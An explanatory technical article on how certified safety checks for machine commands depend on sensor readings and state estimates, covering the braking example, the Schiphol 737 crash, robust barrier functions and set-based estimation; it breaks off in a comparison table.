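# Sensor integrity and state estimates as premises of certified actuator commands

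## What a proof about a command takes for granted

A certified actuator command is an instruction to a motor, valve or vehicle that takes effect only after a proof of its safety passes a check. The command carries the proof, or equivalent evidence, as its certificate. A small component called the checker examines the certificate and either allows or blocks the command. This appeals to people who worry about artificial intelligence because the command can come from any source, even a planner that nobody understands, and the machine will still move only if the proof passes.

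But a proof about a physical action needs facts about the present moment, such as the speed of the car or the distance to the wall, and the checker can get these only from sensors. If a reading is wrong, the machine can crash even though every line of the proof is correct. People disagree about whether this problem defeats proposals for guaranteed-safe AI, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of wrong reading.

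### Provable contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed controlling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at or above the human level across most tasks, by placing dangerous machines under "provable contracts". A provable contract is a rule built into secure hardware, which checks that an action complies with a formal specification before the action happens. Without a proof of safety, a DNA synthesiser under such a contract would not run and a drone would not fly.

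The idea extends proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program obeys the recipient's rules, and the recipient checks the proof instead of trusting the supplier. This works because a proof is easy to check, even though it can be very hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a proof verifier for the Metamath system written in 300 lines of Python. They say people need to understand the specification and the verifier, and can leave the rest to the AI.

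Later work fills in parts of the design. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), an AI agent attaches a short certificate to each action, which a verifier checks without repeating the agent's computation. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a gate, the Airlock, that checks a proof for each operation an agent requests. The proof must cover every permitted state of the system that is consistent with a published view of it, so the result still holds if the view omits a fact. If an entry in the view is false, the result may not hold, because the proof may not have covered the system's real state.

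A robot can also gate its commands without a proof. Thea, the robot software in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), takes a fresh sensor reading before the base moves, blocks navigation if no direction is clear, and shortens movements to the free distance. These checks are fixed code that the AI model controlling the robot cannot skip or override. They would still allow the robot to move into a glass door that the sensor missed.

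Tegmark and Omohundro list "provably valid sensors" among the open problems at the end of *Provably safe systems*. An attacker might hack a single video camera and alter its stream, so they suggest comparing readings from several sensors and, eventually, using cryptographic signatures and checkable proofs for the state of a physical system. Another item on the list, AI hardware that works only in permitted places, depends on such sensors, since the guarantee would rest on whatever position a satellite-navigation module reports.

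### From the world to the motor

Eight links connect a physical fact to a moving part. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, they are as follows.

1. The physical quantity is the real gap between car and obstacle. Together with the car's real speed it makes up the state, the set of quantities on which safety depends.
2. The sensor responds to some effect of that quantity. A radar, for instance, times an echo.
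3. The digital reading is the number that the sensor's electronics produce from the echo. It has limited precision and belongs to one moment, which is already past.
4. The message carries the reading to the computer, often with a label that marks it as usable or not. It can arrive late or altered, or fail to arrive.
5. The estimator combines the message with earlier readings, other sensors and a model of motion into a state estimate, say 30 m.
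6. The state premise is the statement about the present that the safety proof assumes and does not prove: "the gap is 30 m".
7. The proof check confirms that safety follows from the premise and the rules of motion.
8. The actuator, here the engine or the brakes, turns the approved command back into a physical effect.

Cameras and laser scanners need one more stage between the reading and the estimate. A perception system, usually a neural network, turns an image or a cloud of points into a statement such as "lorry, 30 m ahead".

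Software engineers distinguish monitored variables, which are quantities in the world, from the input variables that the program receives. They also distinguish the program's output variables from the controlled variables that the outputs are supposed to change (Bredereke 2002, *Engineering of Embedded Software Systems*). The design document has to describe how monitored variables relate to inputs (IN) and how outputs relate to controlled variables (OUT). A proof about the program alone covers only the relation between its inputs and outputs.

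Verification from mathematical model to machine code has become very good. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes VeriPhy, a chain of tools that carries a proof about a mathematical model of a machine down to machine code for particular processors. Such a proof does not make a radar accurate, so the trusted base, meaning all components whose failure can make the safety conclusion false, extends well beyond a 300-line verifier. It includes the antenna, the wiring, the clock that timestamps the readings and the estimator's model of motion.

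### If the premise holds, the command is safe

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), give a theorem of the kind a certificate might contain. A car at position p moves at speed v towards an obstacle at position o. Its brakes provide a deceleration B, and disturbances can weaken that by at most d. The condition is

o − p > v² / (2(B − d)).

If the condition holds at the start and the constants lie in their stated ranges, p stays smaller than o through every sequence of accelerating and braking that the controller allows. The variables stand for the car's real position and speed, but a computer on the road can only use estimates of them. The theorem is still true when it does so, but it no longer applies to the car.

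Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), its brakes slow it at 8 m/s², and a new command takes effect every 0.1 s. If the car keeps its speed for 0.1 s, it covers 2 m and then needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m to stop, for a total of 27 m. The certificate for "keep this speed until the next command" therefore establishes that the command is safe if the gap is more than 27 m.

The sensor reports a gap of 30 m, so the check passes, but the true gap is 25 m. Even if the car brakes as soon as a new command can take effect, it has only 23 m left and hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 23), about 5.7 m/s or 20 km/h. If the sensor keeps overstating the gap by 5 m, the next check uses 28 m and also passes. The third check uses 26 m and fails, but by then the true gap is 21 m, and the car hits the obstacle at 8 m/s.

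Checking the readings against the laws of motion would not have exposed the error. Fulton and Platzer use a method called ModelPlex, which turns a safety proof into a formula that the machine can evaluate while it runs. One version of the formula tests whether the observed movement agrees with the equations in the proof. The readings here pass that test because the reported gap shrinks by 2 m every tenth of a second, as it should at 20 m/s. The test would catch a sudden jump in the readings but not a constant offset.

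The premise also includes the car's speed and braking. If the sensor correctly measures the gap as 30 m but the speed is really 22 m/s, the car needs about 32.5 m to stop, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If both readings are correct but a wet road cuts the braking to 5 m/s², the stopping distance rises to 42 m. The error is then in the model of the car, which a better distance sensor would not correct.

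Verification researchers mostly state these conditions openly. Fulton and Platzer write that their guarantees apply only as long as the model of the environment is accurate. *Planning to Stop* (2026), on certified robot motion, lists "valid enclosures" among the conditions for its guarantee to carry over to a moving robot. These are regions that actually contain what the proof places inside them. *Synchronous Programming with Refinement Types* (2024) acknowledges that its language, MARVeLus, cannot enforce such assumptions while the program runs.

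### Four ways for the premise to fail

A system can report a 25 m gap as 30 m for several reasons, and the remedy for one may not work for another.

Every working sensor is subject to ordinary error from noise, rounding, imperfect calibration and delay. At 20 m/s, a reading that is a quarter of a second old overstates the gap to a stationary obstacle by 5 m. Engineers can measure such errors in advance and state an error bound, a limit on how far the estimate may be from the truth, which the proof can then allow for. With a bound of 5 m, the car in the example would need a reported gap of more than 32 m, so the command at 30 m would fail the check.

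A faulty sensor operates outside its specification, so the error bound that engineers measured on healthy devices no longer applies. A car's radar, for example, may keep reporting a distance of 30 m as the car drives on. Self-tests can catch some faults, and a second sensor can catch more if it does not share the defect. Two identical units with the same corroded connector may give the same wrong reading.

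Deception is harder to handle because the sensor still works. In spoofing, an attacker manipulates the signal or the scene so that the sensor reports something false. An attacker can add 5 m to the range that a radar or laser scanner measures by producing an echo that arrives about 33 nanoseconds late. Past error statistics are little help, since the attacker chooses the size and timing of the error, and a spare sensor of the same type may well pick up the same false echo. Defences include authenticating the signal, testing the sensor with secret patterns, and combining sensors that work on different physical principles. Some designs also put readings that the device has cryptographically signed into the certificate. The signature guards against someone altering the data afterwards, as in Tegmark and Omohundro's case of the hacked camera, but not against spoofing, because a spoofed device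 still produces a valid signature for the false reading.

Perception software can also misread an accurate image. For example, the camera delivers a flawless image, but the network classifies a low, empty trailer as part of the road, so the system measures the gap to the lorry in front of the trailer. Signing the image does not help, and neither does a second camera that feeds the same network. It is also unclear what one would prove about the network, since Fulton and Platzer call the formal specification of correct perception an open problem. Engineers can gather statistical evidence of how often and how badly the network errs under stated conditions, or add a check that does not depend on the network.

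The checker receives the same number in all four failures, so it cannot tell them apart without additional information from another part of the system.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009 a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 km short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine of the 135 people on board. Its autothrottle, the computer that sets engine thrust, followed a rule of the same form as the braking condition: if certain premises about the flight are true, reduce the thrust. The aircraft had no proof checker. The Dutch Safety Board's official investigation report, *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), reconstructs what happened when one of those premises was false.

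The rule belongs to a mode called "retard flare", which idles the engines just before touchdown. The mode can engage only when the height is below 27 feet, the flaps are extended beyond 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle is controlling speed, and the aircraft is not holding a selected altitude or climbing or descending to one. The height comes from a radio altimeter, which times a radio signal to the ground and back. The aircraft had two of these altimeters, and the left one gave −8 feet while the right one gave the correct height.

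The autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter and would have switched to the right one only if the left one's data had been labelled unusable, but the data was labelled "normal". The reading of −8 feet was within the instrument's design range, though no real height produces it, since even on the ground valid readings run from −2 to −6 feet. At 2,000 feet the crew selected a new descent mode, which satisfied the last remaining condition, and the autothrottle moved the thrust levers to idle.

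Meanwhile the autopilot, which used the correct altimeter, kept raising the nose to hold the aircraft on its path to the runway, and the aircraft slowed. The crew had selected 144 knots, but the speed had fallen to 107 when the stall warning came at about 460 feet. Someone pushed the thrust levers forward, but the autothrottle was still engaged and pulled them back. Full thrust came nine seconds after the warning, which was too late for the aircraft to recover.

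The Dutch Safety Board attributed this to more than the altimeter. Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the normal path, where low thrust looks normal. The crew had not finished preparing for the landing by 1,000 feet and should have abandoned the approach. They then failed to notice the falling speed and mishandled the recovery. When presenting its findings, the Board noted that other crews had always coped with similar altimeter trouble. The same aircraft had entered the same mode on two flights in the preceding two days and landed safely.

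Still, tests after the accident confirmed that the autothrottle responded as designed to a height labelled "normal", so a proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the accident. The investigators did not find a single cause for the false height. The left altimeter's computer passed its self-test even after the crash. Its manufacturer suggested that the signal might have gone straight from the transmitting antenna to the receiving one, in which case the altimeter was timing a real signal that had never reached the ground. Recorded data showed 148 false heights on this aircraft over ten months and 1,143 flights, and pilots had reported only a few of them.

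The aircraft's other altimeter provided evidence throughout that the −8 feet reading was wrong. From 2006, new aircraft of this family came with software that compares the two heights and allows the mode only if they are within 20 feet of each other. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, had an autothrottle from another manufacturer and could not use the software. In the Board's tests, even this software did not always prevent the engines from going to idle too early.

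## Proving safety for the true state when only an estimate is known

A checker that puts estimates into the braking theorem proves only that the command is safe if the estimates are right. In the example, the gap would have to be exactly 30 m and the speed exactly 20 m/s, and no sensor is that accurate. Control engineers therefore try to prove that the command is safe for every state within the error bound. The state premise then changes from "the gap is 30 m" to "the gap is between 28 and 32 m", which can be true nearly all the time if the sensor is working properly.

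### Checking the worst case

An estimate and its error bound define a state set, the set of all possible true states. The checker allows a command only if the command is safe for every state in the set. If the set contains the true state, an allowed command is safe for it, even if the exact state is unknown.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) expresses the safety check as a maximum. The checker computes how far the command would violate each safety constraint in each possible state, and approves the command only if the largest violation is zero or less. The set of possible states grows when a reading is old or something blocks the sensor's view, so a command that passed a moment ago may now fail.

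A state set usually contains infinitely many states, but in the braking example the checker needs to test only the worst one, because a shorter gap and a higher speed both make it harder to stop in time. Suppose the estimates are 30 ± 2 m and 20 ± 0.5 m/s. In the worst case, the gap is 28 m and the speed is 20.5 m/s. The car then covers 2.05 m before the next command and needs 20.5² / (2 × 8) = 26.27 m to stop, for a total of 28.3 m. This is more than the 28 m gap, so the checker refuses the command to keep this speed, although it accepted the same command when it treated the estimates as exact.

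### Monitoring through imperfect sensors

This check still relies on the model of motion. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) shows how to test the model against the readings while the machine runs. It extends ModelPlex, which derives runtime checks from a safety proof, to quantities that the machine can measure only with an error of up to Δ. The monitors have to raise the alarm before a collision happens, because a car cannot undo a collision the way a program can stop and raise an exception after detecting an error.

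The method needs an invariant, a condition that guarantees the current state is safe and stays true through every step of the verified model. For the car, it could be that the gap is longer than the braking distance.

Engineers do the laborious part, a proof, before the machine runs. They assume that the invariant holds for every value within Δ of the current reading, and prove that it will also hold for every value within Δ of the next reading, whatever command the controller may choose. This requirement is hard for a controller to meet, because successive readings can err in opposite directions. With Δ = 2 m, a reading of 30 m allows a true gap of 28 m. After the car has moved 2 m, the true gap is 26 m and the next reading may be 24 m, which allows a gap as small as 22 m. The controller may keep the car's speed only if the invariant would hold even at 22 m. Mitsch and Platzer leave the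 design of such controllers to other researchers.

While the machine runs, the monitor tests at each new reading whether some possible true value near the previous reading could have led, under the model and the command, to some possible true value near the new one. One such run of the model is enough, even if it is not what really happened. The offline proof covers every run of the model, so after this one the invariant holds for all values within Δ of the new reading, including the true value.

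A passed check therefore guarantees that the true state satisfies the invariant, but not that the machine has followed the model. Small deviations can go undetected within the sensor error and add up. In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, an aircraft measures the constant speed of another aircraft with an error of up to 0.1, so two readings can differ by at most 0.2. A monitor that compares only consecutive readings accepts 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. But no constant speed is consistent with all three, since the first reading allows a speed of at most 0.6 and the last requires at least 0.7. Mitsch and Platzer's improved monitor detects this because it tracks the range of values consistent with the whole history.

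When a check fails, a fallback controller takes over. If the fault lies in the command, the monitor catches it before it reaches the actuators, and the invariant still holds. The monitor can detect a departure from the model of motion only in the next reading, after it has happened. For this case, Mitsch and Platzer prove that the fallback would have kept the system safe if it had taken over when the departure began, which doesn't guarantee safety when it takes over later.

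They also assume "non-faulty sensors", meaning no reading is off by more than Δ. A sensor that always overstates the gap by 5 m would therefore pass their monitor, as it passed the original ModelPlex test.

### Control barrier functions

A monitor accepts or rejects a command. Many control engineers prefer a filter that replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one, usually by means of a control barrier function.

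Let the state x change at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the machine moves by itself and g how the command u affects it. Engineers choose a function h that is zero or positive in the safe states and negative in all others. The rate at which h changes is then F(x) + G(x)u, where F comes from the machine's own motion and G from the command. The function h is a control barrier function if every safe state has some command for which

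F(x) + G(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality lets h fall quickly while the machine is far from danger, but not at all once h reaches zero. If the machine starts in a safe state, and its controller always satisfies the inequality and responds to the state without abrupt jumps, the machine never leaves the safe states.

For the car, h can be the gap minus the braking distance, which is v²/16 at a braking rate of 8 m/s². If u is the acceleration, then F = −v and G = −v/8. With α(h) = 10h, the car may keep its speed as long as 10h is at least v. At 20 m/s, h must be at least 2 m and the gap at least 27 m, the same figure as before.

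### What the error bound adds

The filter has to satisfy the inequality at the true state x, but it can evaluate it only at the estimate x̂. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, bridge the gap with Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of a function limits how much its value can change per unit of change in the state. Let L₁, L₂ and L₃ be the constants of F, α(h) and G, and let ε be the error bound, so that x and x̂ are at most ε apart. Then, between the estimate and the true state,

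- F changes by at most L₁ε,
- α(h) changes by at most L₂ε, and
- G(x)u changes by at most L₃ε‖u‖, where ‖u‖ is the size of the command.

The left side of the inequality can therefore be lower at the true state than at the estimate by at most the sum of these three amounts. The filter makes up for this by demanding that much more at the estimate:

F(x̂) + G(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖).

Any command that satisfies this condition also satisfies the original inequality at the true state. A function h for which such a command always exists is a measurement-robust control barrier function. The last term penalises large commands, because their effect is harder to predict when the state is uncertain. When ε = 0, the condition reduces to the original one.

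This approach is very cautious for the car. The errors of 2 m and 0.5 m/s combine to ε = √(2² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.06. The constants near the estimate are about L₁ = 1, L₂ = 27.5 and L₃ = 1/8. For full braking, the left side is 50 and the right side is about 61, so the filter rejects it. The filter would accept only braking at nearly 13 m/s², which the car cannot deliver. Yet full braking is safe for every state in the set, since the car needs at most 26.27 m and has at least 28 m. The filter is too cautious partly because the single number ε bounds both the error in metres and the error in metres per second, as if the speed could also be wrong by 2 m/s.

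*A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this caution rules out every command. The state is a single number with an estimate of 1 and a true value between 0.95 and 1.05. G changes sign over this range, so the same push can help or harm depending on the true state. The measurement-robust condition then has no solution, although the command u = 2 satisfies the original inequality for every possible state. This command works because the machine's own motion compensates wherever the push does harm. A method that bounds each term separately does not account for this. Tan and colleagues keep the terms together and use duality, a standard result of optimisation theory, to turn the infinitely many conditions into a problem that a computer can solve at every step.

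### Tests on a Segway and a robot dog

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues tested the method on a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle, in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021). A stereo camera estimated the Segway's position, and the Segway had to stay behind a line 2 m from its starting point while an operator drove it forward at 1 m/s. The researchers compared the camera with a motion-capture system and chose 0.4 m as the error bound. The filter ran on the vehicle 250 times per second.

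With an ordinary barrier function, the estimated position stayed behind the line, but the true position crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the measurement-robust version, both stayed behind it. The test shows that the extra terms matter on real hardware, but it covered only one simple scenario. Cosner and colleagues found some of the Lipschitz constants by sampling states in simulation and taking the steepest slope, so the proof would be invalid if the slope were steeper somewhere between the samples.

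*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, August 2026) replaces the extra terms with a safety margin that a small neural network computes from the estimate and its error bound. The researchers first trained the network to imitate a cautious formula, which uses the worst case for the machine's own motion but only the estimate for the effect of the command. They then trained it further on simulated runs, rewarding it for smaller margins wherever these did not lead to collisions.

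They tested it on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had to pass two obstacles using only its own estimate of its position. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot collided in three of ten runs with the ordinary filter and in none of ten with the learned filter. That is a small sample, since a filter that fails one time in ten would still complete ten runs without a collision about a third of the time. Simulations of a quadrotor drone give more support. At the larger of two reported error levels, 17.7% of 1,000 flights using the ordinary filter ended in a collision, compared with none using the learned filter.

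The learned filter has no safety proof, as Rober and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot supply a certificate by itself. For the cautious formula used to train it, they give an inequality that shows, once a command is chosen, whether that command is safe for every state in the set. The inequality can be tested on any command, so a checker could also apply it to the learned filter's output and block commands that fail.

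### Old readings

Delay fits into the same framework because an old reading differs from the present value. One way to handle it is to add a fixed allowance to the error bound. The allowance has to cover the highest speed the car ever reaches, so if that is 40 m/s, a quarter-second delay adds 10 m. Predicting the present value usually adds less. For a car that has been travelling at 20 ± 0.5 m/s, the prediction subtracts 5 m from a reading of that age, and the uncertainty in speed adds only about 0.13 m to the error.

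Commands can also take effect late. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) points out that a filter that doesn't account for the delay checks the current state although its command will act on a later one, and that this mismatch can lead to accidents. The remedy is to check the state predicted for the moment when the command takes effect. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) predicts that state from the current state and the commands already sent but not yet in effect, and adds a margin based on a bound on the prediction error. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) treats known delays in digital controllers, which update their commands only at fixed intervals.

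Predictions become less accurate with time, especially if other objects are moving. A vehicle ahead that unexpectedly brakes at 8 m/s² shortens the gap by an extra 0.25 m in a quarter of a second, but by 4 m in a full second. The checker also needs the age of each reading, so a wrong timestamp can make the state premise false even if the measurement was perfect.

Or gives the example of a warehouse robot that moves at 1.2 m/s with a delay of 0.25 s, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.2 m, so it needs 0.95 m to stop. If a pallet blocks its view and only 0.8 m of clear floor is certain, the checker should refuse the motion, whatever confidence the AI model assigned to it. The danger is that a motor controller would accept the command if it treated a map made before the pallet was there as current.

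### When no command is left

Fewer commands pass as the error bound grows. The table shows this for the car with an estimated gap of 30 m and a speed of 20 ± 0.5 m/s. The car carries out the command for 0.1 s and must then still be able to stop by braking at 8 m/s².

| Error bound on the gap | Gap that is certain | Commands that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 30 m | Acceleration up to about 6.3 m/s² |
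| ±1 m | 29 m | Acceleration up to about 2.6 m/s² |
| ±2 m | 28 m | Only braking, at about 1.2 m/s² or more |
| ±3 m | 27 m | Only braking, at about 5.1 m/s² or more |
| ±4 m | 26 m | None |

In the last row, even full braking cannot be proven safe, because it needs 26.3 m in the worst case. Blocking every command does not make a moving car safe, so the machine needs a fallback action. The previous certificate showed that the car could carry out the last command and then brake in time. If the error bound it used was true, full braking is still safe, even though the new reading is too imprecise for a new proof.

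Uncertainty about direction can also leave no command that is safe in every possible state. Suppose a robot is heading for a post and cannot tell whether the post is slightly to its left or right. Steering left is safe in some of the possible states and steering right in others, but neither is safe in all of them. In the simulations by Rober and colleagues, filters that required one command to be safe for the whole state set often slowed the robot down, and in some runs the robot avoided a collision but did not reach the goal.

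Some designs keep a command available by weakening the guarantee. Dean and colleagues mention a common fix that allows the filter to violate the safety condition slightly at a high penalty. The robust barrier functions in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) protect the original safe region while the errors are small. When the errors exceed a threshold, the functions protect only a larger region, which can include states the designers wanted to rule out. In the quadrotor simulations, 3.8% and 15.5% of flights collided under two filters of this kind.

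van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, keep the full guarantee by planning an escape in advance. Engineers first choose a small region in which a simple backup controller can hold the machine safely, even when it acts on estimates. For a car, the backup controller could be full braking and the region a standstill. At each step, the filter simulates the backup controller from the current estimate and surrounds the predicted path with a tube wide enough to contain the true path. It allows only commands that keep such an escape open, meaning that the whole tube stays safe and ends inside the backup region. The backup command is then always available, within the limits of the actuators.

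This works only if the machine starts in a state with an escape. The tube can also become very wide, because the width given by the general formula grows exponentially with the length of the prediction. Van Wijk and colleagues tested the method in simulations of a simple moving mass and a rotating spacecraft. In the moving-mass simulation, they left out some terms of the proved condition for simplicity.

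### The bound is still a premise

All of these theorems assume that the true state lies in the state set, and that assumption needs justification. van Wijk and colleagues derive their error bound from a limit on the sensor noise and a motion model they assume is exact. Cosner and colleagues measured theirs, so their guarantee extends to a darker room only if the camera is no less accurate there.

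Error bounds for neural networks that interpret images are even harder to justify. In a simulation by Dean and colleagues, a learned model estimated the state of a Segway from camera images. The robust filter was designed for an error of at most 0.2, but the error reached 0.201 during the run. The Segway stayed safe, but strictly speaking the theorem did not cover that run.

A larger violation can be dangerous. Suppose the car's sensor reports 31 ± 2 m and the speed is again 20 ± 0.5 m/s. The gap should be at least 29 m, more than the required 28.3 m, so the command to keep the speed passes the worst-case check. If the sensor overstates the gap by 5 m, the true gap is 26 m. After 0.1 s the car has 24 m left and needs 25 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 4 m/s even with full braking.

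## Computing a set that must contain the true state

A single reading and its error bound give a set of possible states. Earlier readings can make the set smaller, because a car that was near the 100 m mark half a second ago cannot be at 200 m now. Set-membership estimation combines old and new readings in this way. It requires bounds on the errors but no assumption about how likely each error is. If the bounds and the model of motion are correct, the set must contain the true state.

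### Predict, measure, intersect

The method dates from the 1960s. Schweppe (1968), in *Recursive state estimation*, treated disturbances and sensor errors as unknown except for their bounds. He had in mind tracking an evasive target, whose pilot does not manoeuvre at random but cannot exceed the aircraft's limits. The exact set of possible states is usually impractical to calculate, so Schweppe enclosed it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. He called his algorithm "still unproven" because nobody had evaluated its performance.

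Each update has three steps:

1. Predict: move every state in the old set forward with the model of motion, allowing for every possible disturbance.
2. Measure: find all states that could have produced the new reading, given the sensor's error bound.
3. Intersect: keep the states that appear in both sets.

Suppose a car's position on a road lies between 98 and 102 m and its constant speed between 9.5 and 10.5 m/s. After 0.5 s, its position is at least 98 + 4.75 = 102.75 m and at most 102 + 5.25 = 107.25 m. A sensor with an error of up to 1.5 m now reads 106 m, which allows positions from 104.5 to 107.5 m. The new state set for the position is the overlap of the two ranges, 104.5 to 107.25 m.

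If the sensor had read 111 m, the allowed positions would run from 109.5 to 112.5 m, and the car could not have reached any of them. The empty intersection would prove that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. The sensor could be wrong, or the car could have accelerated or started outside the initial range.

A smaller error can do more harm. If the true position is 105 m and the reading is 108.5 m, the sensor is off by 3.5 m. The reading allows positions from 107 to 110 m, and the intersection is [107, 107.25]. The position estimate now appears accurate to within 25 cm, but the whole set lies at least 2 m from the car. The error also distorts the speed estimate. A car that started at 102 m or less needs at least 10 m/s to reach 107 m, so the estimator rules out all lower speeds.

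An accurate reading half a second later would reveal the error. If the true speed is 10 m/s, the car is then at 110 m, while the false set predicts a position between 112 and 112.5 m. A reading of 110 ± 1.5 m does not overlap that range, so no possible state remains. But a constant offset of 3.5 m would go undetected, as constant offsets do with ModelPlex, because every reading would be consistent with a car that started at 102 m instead of 100 m.

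### How this differs from a Kalman filter

Most navigation systems use a Kalman filter, which also makes a prediction and corrects it with each reading. It treats the errors as random and produces a best estimate with a covariance matrix, which describes the expected spread of the error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single quantity lies within three standard deviations of its estimate about 99.7% of the time, but no finite region is certain to contain it.

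Kalman filters and set estimators respond differently to errors that readings share. If a parked car takes 100 position readings, each with a random error of standard deviation 0.1 m, a Kalman filter that treats the errors as independent gives the combined estimate a standard deviation of 0.01 m. If all the readings also share an offset of 1 m, the estimate is wrong by about 100 times that standard deviation. A set estimator with an error bound of 1.5 m would keep the true position in its set as long as no reading's total error exceeds 1.5 m. As *New Results for State Estimation* explains, bounded errors may be systematic, correlated or even fully dependent on each other.

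However, a set does not show which of its states are more likely, and one reading whose error exceeds the assumed bound can permanently exclude the true state. Designers therefore have a reason to choose generous bounds, which make the sets larger but not necessarily enormous. In a simulation in *Data-Driven Set-Based Estimation using Matrix Zonotopes with Set Containment Guarantees* (2021), the sets were about as large as a Kalman filter's three-standard-deviation ellipse.

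The mathematics of the two methods is closely related. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) studied a case in which the initial error, the disturbances and the sensor errors share one budget: the weighted sum of their squares over time must not exceed 1. The set of possible states x is then exactly an ellipsoid,

(x − x̂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x̂) ≤ 1 − δ².

The centre x̂ and the matrix Σ follow the same equations as the estimate and covariance of a Kalman filter. The extra term δ² is a weighted sum of the squared residuals, which are the differences between the readings and their predictions. Larger residuals use up more of the budget, so the ellipsoid shrinks, and it would be empty if δ² exceeded 1. A very small set can therefore mean that the readings are almost inconsistent with the model, as with the 25 cm range above. The Kalman filter's covariance cannot show this, because it does not depend on the values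 of the readings.

Bertsekas and Rhodes considered a shared budget less practical than separate limits on each error at each moment. With separate limits the exact set is no longer an ellipsoid, so they enclosed it in one, as Schweppe had done. Unlike his, their version lets engineers calculate in advance how strongly each reading should correct the estimate.

### Boxes, ellipsoids and zonotopes

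A computer needs a compact description of the set, and the choice of shape affects both its size and the time each update takes.

| Shape | Description | Prediction with a linear model | Intersection with a reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval box | A lower and an upper limit for each quantity | Loses the links between quantities | Exact if the sensor measures one quantity directly |
| Ellipsoid | A centre and a matrix | Needs a larger enclosing ellipsoid once disturbances are added | Needs a larger enclosing ellipsoid |
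| Zonotope | A centre and a list of directions | Exact | Usually needs a larger enclosing zonotope |
| Constrained zonotope | A zonotope with linear equations | Exact | Exact, but the description grows |

A zonotope consists of all points c + Gξ, where c is the centre and each entry of ξ may take any value from −1 to 1. The columns of G are its generators. In the car example, the predicted set of positions and speeds is

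(105, 10) + ξ₁(2, 0) + ξ₂(0.25, 0.5).

The first generator represents the uncertainty about the starting point, and the second represents the uncertainty about the speed. The second also changes the position, since a faster car has travelled further, but a box cannot represent this link between speed and position.

For example, after the false reading of 108.5 m, the exact set of remaining positions and speeds is a triangle with corners at (107, 10), (107, 10.5) and (107.25, 10.5). The smallest box that interval arithmetic produces without the link between position and speed covers speeds from 9.5 to 10.5 m/s and has four times the triangle's area. An ordinary zonotope cannot match the triangle because it is always symmetric about its centre.

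A constrained zonotope can. It describes the sensor error as 1.5ξ₃ and requires the position to agree with the reading:

2ξ₁ + 0.25ξ₂ − 1.5ξ₃ = 3.5.

The left side can reach at most 3.75, so the equation has solutions and the set is not empty. For the reading of 111 m, the right side would be 6, so there would be no solution. With many equations, a computer can test for emptiness by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. *Guaranteed methods based on constrained zonotopes for set-valued state estimation* (2019) gives a numerical example in which the radius of the constrained sets was on average 51.4% of that of ordinary zonotopes.

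However, every reading adds variables and equations, and after hundreds of readings the description of the set becomes unwieldy. Estimators therefore replace the set from time to time with a simpler one that encloses it. The simpler set is still guaranteed to contain the true state, but the estimate is less precise.

### How fast and how tight

Nonlinear motion also makes the computed set larger than necessary, because a computer usually cannot calculate the exact prediction and has to enclose a curved set in a simpler one. A common method evaluates the function at the centre and adds the range of its slope times the offset from the centre. For x² on [1, 3], this gives 4 + [2, 6] × [−1, 1] = [−2, 10], although the true range is [1, 9]. The enclosure contains the true range, but the next prediction starts from the enclosure, so the excess can accumulate.

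*A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems* (Holzinger and Althoff, 2026) compares 14 estimators on the same computer and the same four problems. Two of the problems were versions of an oscillator with two state variables, one mildly and one strongly nonlinear. The other two were chains of 6 and 30 water tanks in which sensors measured only some of the levels. The table gives the mean width of the sets and the time per step for one estimator of each kind. Widths are multiples of the narrowest result among all 14 estimators.

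| Estimator | Mild oscillator | Strong oscillator | 6 tanks | 30 tanks, first 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid (ESO-E) | 1.00, 6.6 ms | Failed | 2.11, 8.6 ms | Failed |
| Zonotope (FRad-B) | 2.46, 2.3 ms | 1.18, 2.3 ms | 1.87, 4.0 ms | 1.93, 13 ms |
| Constrained zonotope (CZN-B) | 1.21, 27 ms | 1.00, 25 ms | 1.37, 95 ms | Failed |
| Interval (pDTDI) | 2.46, 12 ms | 1.28, 12 ms | 1.36, 57 ms | 1.00, 367 ms |

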